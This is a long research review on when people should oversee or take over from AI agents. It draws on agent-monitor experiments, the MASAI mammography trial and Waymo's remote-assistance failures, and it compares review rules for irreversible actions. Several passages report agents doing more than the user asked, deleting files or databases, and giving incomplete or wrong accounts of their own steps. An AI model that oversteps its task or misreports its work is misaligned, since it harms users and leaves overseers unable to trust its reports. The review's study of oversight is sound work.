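Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a rule that covers both effects. Suppose an agent fails a share *p* of its tasks when nobody intervenes. Intervening rescues a share *r* of those failures (the recovery rate) and turns a share *d* of the successes into failures (the disruption rate). Rescues raise the success rate by *pr*, and disruptions lower it by (1 − *p*)*d*:

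change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*), so intervening helps only an agent that fails often enough.

In a pilot with 50 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, an agent built on the small model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, which gives

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

Out of 1,000 tasks, the intervention would turn 107 failures into successes and 62 successes into failures, raising the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. It improves the success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail on more than 82% of tasks (0.56/0.68). If an agent failed only 40% of the time, and the intervention still fixed the same share of failures and spoiled the same share of successes, it would lower the success rate by 29 percentage points.

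The rule is arithmetic, so it always holds for the tasks on which the rates were measured. It predicts results on other tasks only if the rates are similar there. The pilot gave a rough estimate of the disruption rate, because only about five of its 50 tasks succeeded without help. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version of the intervention gained 2.8 points.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

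The interventions in these tests came from a critic, a small model that reads an agent's run and predicts whether it will fail. Its pooled AUROC was 0.94 on 21 tasks not seen in training, though part of that score may come from recognising hard tasks.

The system stepped in whenever the critic's estimated chance of failure was above 60%, up to three times per task. In some runs it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, and in others it let the action stand but added a warning that it might lead to failure. Vasudev and colleagues tried both methods with and without recalibrating the critic. The table compares success without the critic to success with whichever of the four versions did best.

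| Agent's model | Questions that combine several facts (HotPotQA) | General assistance (GAIA) | Simulated household (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on one test and 30 on another. As the rule predicts, the only gains came on household tasks, where agents nearly always failed. Only Qwen's gain is hard to explain by chance. The critic helped most on these tasks even though it had not been trained on them. The table also overstates the critic's benefit because it shows the best version for each case, chosen after the results were known.

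Most of the harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. In one run, the question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic objected, so the agent began to search. The critic then objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On these questions, MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer 3% of the time without the critic and 46% of the time with it.

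Better prediction would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimated how much a perfect critic would improve success on the HotPotQA questions by counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed. The gain was 4 to 8 percentage points. Qwen-3-8B failed 43% of the questions, so even a perfect critic would have prevented fewer than one in five of its failures. Letting an agent try twice and always picking the better attempt would have raised success by 7 to 11 points.

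The low recovery rate is less surprising given that the standard warning was only a notice that the agent's action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider. A person who knows the answer, or knows what the user wants, could rescue far more runs. These results are therefore better evidence about the harm of interrupting an agent than about the value of expert help.

### Training a monitor on the value of help

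The record of a run shows what happened after the agent's choice, but not what would have happened after a different one. To find out, Zhang and colleagues replayed runs in ALFWorld up to a chosen point and tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to the simulation's built-in planner, and quitting. They scored the outcomes as in the example above, deducting a further 0.01 for each step.

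Zhang and colleagues measured each monitor by its regret, the average gap between the outcome of its choice and the best of the three outcomes. A monitor that predicted failure had a regret of 0.51. The same kind of monitor, trained on the same information to predict the outcome of handing over, had a regret of 0.09. Only the training target had changed, so it explains the improvement.

The failure score did poorly because it grouped together runs that needed opposite responses. At points where the score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agents' own confidence scores without changing their order, the calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

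The built-in planner is an unusually good helper, so another test let agents built on two small models hand over to GPT-5.4. The test covered 300 new tasks, and each monitor made its decisions while the agent worked.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Success | Failure | Quit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.39 |
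| Monitor trained to predict failure | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Monitor trained on the outcomes of each option | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.02 |

The monitor trained on outcomes handed over fewer tasks and succeeded more often. It also did better than handing over every task, so handing over more tasks did not always increase success. But quitting every task at the first opportunity would have scored −0.01, almost as high as the best monitor, because a failure lowered the score as much as a success raised it. The two monitors also differed in how they turned their observations into decisions, so this test, unlike the earlier one, does not isolate the effect of the training target.

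The benefit was much smaller when the help was weak. On school mathematics problems and HotPotQA questions, the only intervention was to have the same model check and redo its answer. Training on outcomes lowered regret by 0.03 on the mathematics problems and by 0.02 on HotPotQA, though the HotPotQA difference could be due to chance.

To train such a monitor to escalate to people, a company would need to know what people achieve when they take over at many different points, and how those runs would have ended without them. Researchers can replay a simulated household as often as they like, but they can't undo a real action, such as sending an email, to see what a colleague would have written instead. In one version of the experiment, a quarter of the extra trials gave 92% of the benefit. That would reduce the work, but people would still have to carry out those trials.

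### One alarm, several responses

In research on programming agents, Shi and Assunção argue that researchers should judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. They give the example of an agent that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. Suppose an alarm goes off on every hard task and the agent then starts again. The alarm is right 90% of the time, but the new attempt has the same 10% chance of success as the first. In the recovery-disruption rule, *p* is 0.9, *r* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, so the change in success is zero.

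*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost this result with real agents. A small monitor tracked an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of a set of programming tasks when uninterrupted. At its more sensitive setting, the monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 runs, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. The researchers compared restarting the agent from nothing with restarting it with access to the stopped run's code changes, which it could inspect and choose whether to use. The reported rates imply the following results.

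| Response to the alarm | Failures rescued per 100 runs | Successes lost per 100 runs | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 4.6 | 4.4 | 66.8% |
| Restart with the earlier changes available | 6.6 | 1.4 | 71.8% |

With equally accurate alarms, restarting from nothing gained 0.2 points, while continuing from the agent's partial work gained 5.2. Continuing used 44% more tokens than uninterrupted runs, compared with 18% more for restarting. Most of the advantage of continuing came from doing less damage when the alarm was false. A person who takes over from an agent might also do better by keeping its partial work than by starting again.

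Wang and colleagues also tested written corrections from another model, Claude Sonnet 4. These raised the success rate of a weaker agent from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of the Qwen3.6-27B agent from 66.6% to 63.4%. The researchers think corrections disrupt the reasoning of strong agents. If so, corrections that help an agent today could harm its performance after an upgrade.

Handing a task to a different model has limits too. Shi and Assunção calculated that passing every failed task to a fixed second model would raise success by 6.9 points, assuming that a perfect detector identified the failures. But 45% of the failures were on tasks that none of the seven models solved. People might help with some of these tasks, but the data included no attempts by people.

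### Success and harm

All of these interventions were automatic, and the experiments measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they did harm. This can make stepping in look worse than it is. If the household's owner stops a payment to a fraudster, the run counts as a failure because the agent did not complete its task, even though the household kept its money.

Suppose a wrong payment costs 20 times as much as delaying a correct one, and that a reviewer stops half of the wrong payments and, by mistake, half of the correct ones. If a share *p* of payments are wrong, reviewing them reduces the total cost when

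0.5 × 20*p* > 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above about 5%, leaving aside the reviewer's time. The reviewer does no better than a coin toss, and the break-even rate is still far below the 82% in the ALFWorld pilot. This works only if stopping is safe. An agent that someone interrupts halfway through moving a database could leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

### Agents that ask for help

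A person can also help by supplying information that the agent lacks. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with incomplete instructions, treats the possible gain as the share of runs in which the agent asks, multiplied by the average benefit in those runs. An agent that asks more often does not necessarily benefit more. For example, an agent that asks in half of its runs and gains an average of 4 points in those runs would improve by 2 points overall, while one that asks in a tenth of its runs and gains an average of 40 points would improve by 4.

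In most experiments, a language model plays the person. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent that can discuss its plan with a user and ask for help when it gets stuck. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of 162 general assistance tasks. With a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each task, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. When the simulated user had no notes but ran on a stronger model, the agent completed 42.6% and asked for help in 4.3%.

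The agent asked for help in 10% of tasks, so even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the requests would account for only 10 points of the 21.6-point improvement. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans beforehand and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had not produced one. The experiment therefore supports involving a knowledgeable user throughout a task more strongly than it supports waiting for the agent to ask.

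Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from the instructions for long tasks and let agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 60.5% when one piece of information was missing, but was 73.7% when it could ask questions. With two pieces missing, being able to ask raised the rate from 38.7% to 80.6%. Across five models, the gains ranged from about 11 to 42 percentage points. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked, so the rates for single attempts would be lower.

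Agents do much worse when they have to discover that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks in programming and database queries. Each task contained three to five gaps or contradictions, most of which became apparent only as the agent worked. A simulated colleague would resolve a gap if the agent asked about it specifically. In the table, a task again counts as solved if one of three attempts worked.

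| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The colleague's answers helped a great deal, but the agents rarely obtained all of them. In the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked the colleague about 61% of the gaps. If it spotted each gap independently at that rate, it would find all four gaps in a typical task 14% of the time. The test is deliberately harsh, because an agent that misses a single gap almost always fails. Newer models may do better.

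In 45% of one category of its failures, Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work without getting help. The GPT models more often acted confidently on mistaken beliefs. A rule that escalates cases when the agent expresses doubt in its reasoning could catch the first kind of failure but would probably miss the second. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

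Agents may better judge when to ask for help if they rate their uncertainty about the user's request separately from their confidence in the next action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested agents that did this and asked a question whenever their uncertainty about the request passed a threshold. In a version of ALFWorld where half of the requests were incomplete, these agents scored 73% higher than agents using a single confidence score on a combined measure of whether they asked when they should and only then. This measure does not show how much the answers helped.

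### When the answer arrives

Help can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 6,000 times on tasks with missing information and supplied the correct information at different points. The agents could not ask for it, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that required several tools.

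| When the information arrived | Missing information about the goal | Missing information about which data or files to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through a run as at the start, but by 30% it had lost about three quarters of its benefit. Information about data or files lost its value more gradually, but agents that received it near the end did worse than if they had never received it. The samples for each kind of information were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because an agent that has spent most of a run building the wrong report has little time left to start over.

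This is a problem for escalation triggered by signs of trouble during a run. Monitors of programming agents get better at telling good runs from bad runs of the same task only after many steps, when clarifying the goal may no longer help. Agents' own questions also tend to come late. In 300 further sessions in which agents could ask a simulated user questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

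Simulated users answer immediately, are nearly always right and never tire of questions, whereas real people may misunderstand what they are asked. The reviewers in the previous section missed many errors even when looking directly at them. People may welcome more questions, since several of the 12 who tried Magentic-UI wanted it to ask more when a task was vague. Two preferred getting several questions at once to being interrupted repeatedly.

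*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It used 69 groups of tasks in running computer systems, based on real incidents, and varied how clear the instructions were while keeping the safe action the same. It recorded whether agents acted on the wrong target or did more than the user had asked, and counted requests for clarification separately. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instructions left the target unclear. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect, so agents cannot be relied on to take more care when more is at stake. Asking the user before such actions would be especially useful, because the user usually knows which system they meant and can answer briefly.

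## Evidence from medicine and driverless cars

Most experiments on human help for AI agents simulate the people, and few measure harm. Breast screening programmes and driverless taxi companies already use software to choose which cases get more human attention. Both have countable outcomes, such as missed cancers and delayed ambulances.

### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University, and most of the mammograms they read show no sign of cancer. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers tested whether software could choose which mammograms needed a second reader.

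The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the software's coverage, in the terms used for agents, was zero. The trial tested how to allocate radiologists' attention, not whether a machine can safely act without review. The software sorted scans by risk rather than confidence, so a scan that almost certainly showed a cancer went to two radiologists. A pure confidence rule would have let the software decide that scan alone.

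Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read with AI support or in the standard way. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. In standard reading, each scan is read twice, so 1,000 scans take 2,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves about 1,120, which is one reading for every scan and a second for roughly 120 of them.

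Radiologists with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, without a significant rise in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures of 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000 for the first 80,033 women in the trial. That earlier difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

These figures do not count the cancers that radiologists missed. Researchers estimate those later by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly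 cleared.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support than with standard reading (about 82 cancers compared with 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result met that test, but the trial did not show that AI support lowers the rate.

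The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity with AI support was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, and would still have been 78% if the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76.

Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI support. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel favours early detection as the explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening could help settle this, since it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if radiologists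 had only found them earlier.

MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can direct scarce experts to the cases that need them most. It cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks on the images, because the radiologists had both. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the software's results from the two radiologists. If the risk score passed a set level, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it, so the software could only add human attention.

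### Software that decides the clear cases

In 2022, Leibig and colleagues studied a system closer to agent escalation. Their software would classify mammograms as normal or suspicious when it was confident and leave the rest to a radiologist. CoDoC, which researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions presented in 2023, adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic model. It learns from past cases which of the model's scores are more reliable than a clinician's judgement, and defers to the clinician for the others.

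Both teams tested their systems on old records of cases that clinicians had already judged, and calculated what would have happened if the software had decided some of them. This is an inexpensive way to compare thresholds, and it is safe because every patient still had a human reading. But it assumes that clinicians would judge the referred cases as they had in ordinary work. A radiologist who received only the uncertain scans would see a very different mix, and might look harder because cancers were more common or tire faster because every case was difficult.

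Old records also lack the results of tests that nobody ordered. If the software would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists cleared, researchers have to rely on her later medical history to judge which decision was right.

Later studies in working clinics kept human readers. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied AI in Germany, where the national programme requires two radiologists to interpret mammograms. These studies therefore provide little direct evidence about what happens when software clears a patient without human review.

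### How a driverless car gets help

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities without a person watching each car. When a car encounters a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a question to a remote member of staff, who looks at the scene and answers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The car's software decides whether to use the answer and controls the steering and braking throughout.

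Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio works only if cars rarely need help and each request is quick. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that a request typically takes seconds, after which the agent returns to a shared pool.

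Other companies give their staff more control. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey in a letter that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Several companies also design their cars to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. But all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot calculate coverage for these cars.

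Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This suggests that the whole system can be safe in ordinary conditions. The figure doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from remote help, because the cars have many other safeguards and Waymo has not compared them with cars that operate without remote help.

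A driverless car can request human help at the right moment and still do the wrong thing, as happened in Austin, Texas. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas.

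The car had already stopped, so the human agent's wrong answer made the outcome worse. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The senator's office points out that every company had promised its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But this car was unsure of the same fact that the agent got wrong, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer.

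### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to stop at dark signals and take turns with other drivers. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the junction for the reply.

Waymo (2026) gave its account to California's utilities regulator in January, and the city replied the next month in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). Together they show how the problem grew.

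| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo begins to detect dark signals. Its cars have few problems for the first few hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
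| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire. A Waymo car blocks one of their units. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also describes a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and added to the congestion. Many of the cars stopped to wait for permission to cross, although they could usually handle a dark junction.

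Remote assistance works in normal conditions because different cars tend to need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1% of the time (Waymo does not publish the real figure). On average, 30 agents are then busy, and if the requests are independent, the cars will almost never need more than 70 at once. Now suppose that 829 of the cars enter an area without power and need an agent 10% of the time. Those cars alone need 83 agents on average, and the whole fleet needs about 105, so with 70 agents the backlog would keep growing.

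Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some news reports wrongly described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The cars resolved over 96% of the stops by driving on, but people had to retrieve just over 60 vehicles. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total is not a count of delayed confirmations.

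Waiting also created work for other people. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city knows of at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved driverless cars, while Waymo knows of two. City officials warn that their records were not made for this purpose and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power failure.

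Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the backlog, although the design of the cars contributed. Stopping to request help in uncertain situations makes sense for one car, but it can block a street when hundreds of cars do it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote in a commentary for Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

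### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main response was to make its cars request remote assistance less often. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information about why the signals are dark. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director telling the city's supervisors that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about broken signals.

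This lowers the threshold for one kind of case when the cars have a good explanation for what they see. It resembles the queueing result that a system should escalate less as its backlog grows, but Waymo's change also depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Whether it is safe depends on how often a remote agent's answer had prevented a mistake at a dark junction. If this was rare, the confirmations mostly added delay, but if it was common, Waymo has reduced traffic jams by accepting a higher risk of crashes.

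Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training and started prioritising urgent problems. But according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the company would not say when it would increase its operational capacity or how many remote operators it had for each car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a state law taking effect in July would require companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. One supervisor compared this with the wait of more than 50 minutes in December.

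The fix for dark signals did not prevent other kinds of gridlock. Waymo cars contributed to traffic jams during the Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor then asked for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo said it had tracked that storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Taking cars off the road before a storm does not require anyone to answer requests in time, but it works only when someone can forecast the emergency.

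Companies that run many copies of one agent could face the same problem. If a supplier changed the layout of its invoices, thousands of agents might lose confidence on the same morning and send every invoice to the same few reviewers. A company that staffed for an average day would have no warning of this in its usual figures.

### When people and AI do better together

Referral assumes that a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone.

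The better of the two is a demanding benchmark. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI model 90%, and the doctor with the model's advice 87%. A hospital that had relied on doctors alone would gain seven percentage points of accuracy by adding the model, but one that had relied on the model alone would lose three by adding the doctor. A company deciding whether to have a person oversee an agent is in the second hospital's position whenever the agent is better at the task.

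Combining people with AI tended to reduce performance on tasks that involved making decisions. It worked better on tasks that involved creating content, and when people outperformed the AI to begin with, as MIT Sloan also notes in its summary. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The automation bias described earlier would make that judgement worse in people who are not good at the task.

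The experiments covered many ways of combining people and AI, and selective referral can avoid some of these losses. Suppose the model that is right 90% of the time is confident in 80% of cases, where it is right 98% of the time, and unsure about the rest, where it is right only 58% of the time. If a doctor takes over the unsure cases and gets 80% of them right, overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.944

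This accuracy is higher than either the model's or the doctor's alone. If the doctor, like the model, gets only 58% of the referred cases right because they are hard for everyone, referral gains nothing. If the doctor gets 50% right, overall accuracy falls to 88.4%, which is worse than the model alone. The benefit of referral therefore depends on how the person compares with the machine on the referred cases rather than across all cases.

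The experiments also predate the current generation of models. As AI improves, people outperform it on fewer tasks, so the favourable condition becomes rarer. But a person can still improve the result if their mistakes differ from the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. The study combined several independent opinions on each case, whereas a reviewer who sees an agent's proposed action first does not give an independent opinion.

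### Conditions that agents often lack

Breast screening consists of one task that radiologists repeat many times, so the researchers could set the risk levels in advance and expect future mammograms to look much like past ones. Driving is more varied, but Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic signals in one day, and the company could change how all its cars responded to them. A general-purpose agent may repair a program and then book flights. A threshold that suits one job may be far too low for the other, and there may never be enough cases of either to check whether the threshold is right.

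The reviewers' training differs too. Radiologists are doctors who specialise in reading scans. Waymo requires its remote agents to hold a driving licence and checks their driving history, though the school bus incident shows that these requirements do not prevent simple errors. An office worker who approves an agent's database commands may have no training in databases, and the household's owner has none in detecting forged invoices.

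Screening outcomes also become known, even if it takes two years. Without the interval cancers, the MASAI researchers could have reported how many cancers they found but not how many they missed. Even with about 53,000 women in each group, they could not tell whether the 12% drop in interval cancers was real. If it was, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. To test whether referral reduces a similarly rare harm by a similar amount, a company would need as many runs in each group and would have to find out how each one ended. For some failures, such as an agent leaving an important source out of a research report, nobody may ever check.

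Finally, waiting for a human is safer in some situations than in others. A mammogram can wait for a second reader without obstructing anyone. A car can wait safely in a parking space but not in front of an ambulance, so its safe option depends on where it is when its confidence drops. The risk of waiting varies even more for agents. Holding a payment overnight usually does little harm, but stopping halfway through a database move can be worse than finishing it.

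## Other ways to decide what a person must review

A company can choose which actions need review without looking at the agent's confidence. It can base the choice on whether an action can be undone, how much damage it could do, or whether the user authorised it. It can also check actions at random, or have a person approve the agent's plan instead of its individual steps. Each method catches failures that a confidence threshold misses, but each has drawbacks.

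### A database that looks disposable

Suppose an agent is cleaning up after a software test and finds a database called "orders-tmp". It is 99% confident that the database is a disposable copy. In fact, a shop's website has been saving customers' orders there for months, because someone forgot to switch it back after a repair. If the agent has to ask a person only when its confidence is below 95%, it deletes the database without asking.

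A rule requiring a person to approve any database deletion would stop the agent, however confident it was. The reviewer might make the same mistake, but could also check whether anything is using the database or back it up first.

Chow's rule leads to the same result if the company includes the size of the possible loss. If deleting a live database is 10,000 times as bad as a review, the threshold for that action is 99.99%, and the agent's 99% confidence is below that. A single threshold for all actions fails here because it doesn't account for the larger possible loss from this deletion.

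But the estimate of the damage has to come from evidence independent of the agent's judgment, such as the type of command or a record of who used the database that morning. An agent that wrongly classifies the database as disposable will also rate the deletion as harmless, so neither rule will send the deletion to a person for review.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Reviewing only irreversible actions could take very little time. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would review eight of them, compared with 100 under the best confidence threshold in the earlier example.

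This rule misses harm that people could reverse but don't notice in time. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that shows a programming agent what each command changed, so that the agent can undo it. In 102 tasks, the user made an ordinary request, such as running a tool, but the tool also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. The agent undid changes in 66 runs. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

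A limit on damage catches large mistakes whether or not anyone can reverse them. The household could require approval for payments over £500, though someone would then have to approve a few legitimate ones, such as the annual insurance. That would not stop 50 wrong payments of £50, so the household would also need a monthly cap. Neither limit would stop the forged invoice for the usual amount, but requiring approval for the first payment to any new bank account would.

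The possible damage is harder to judge for a command than for a payment. Wu and colleagues give the example of "make clean", a command that programmers use to remove leftover files. Each project defines what "clean" does, so the command deletes only those files in one project and deletes the source code and its history in another.

The Caper system saves a snapshot before running each command in an isolated environment. It then gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In one test, a user asked for a routine database update, but the agent's command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model rejected the changes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

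On the 102 tasks with hidden damage, 7.8% of runs ended in harm with Caper, compared with 72% with no approval step. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Observing a command's effects mainly reduced false alarms. When the model had to predict the effects from the files instead, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 62% of the harmless tasks.

Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so Wu and colleagues disconnected the test environment from the internet. Caper would help with the orders database only if the company could run the deletion on a copy. A tool could also behave well in the test environment and cause harm later.

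### Random checks

In the 1,000-action example, nobody reviews the 900 actions in which the agent is 99% confident. If the true error rate in this group rose to 3%, the confidence scores would not reveal it. A person who checked 20 of these actions at random each day would check 600 in a month. At the expected error rate of 1%, a reviewer who missed nothing would find about six errors. Finding 18 would be strong evidence that the scores were wrong.

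Random checks are therefore useful for testing a threshold but prevent little harm directly. Twenty checks a day would stop about 2% of the errors in this group if done before the agent acted, and none if done afterwards. They are also almost no use against very rare disasters. If one action in a million were catastrophic, the sample would include such an action about once every 137 years.

The reviewer should check the record of what the agent did rather than rely on the agent's explanation. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own steps is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

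### Reviewing the plan

Approving a plan takes one decision per task instead of one per step. The reviewer can catch a misunderstood goal before the agent starts work, when a correction is most useful. People also seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often.

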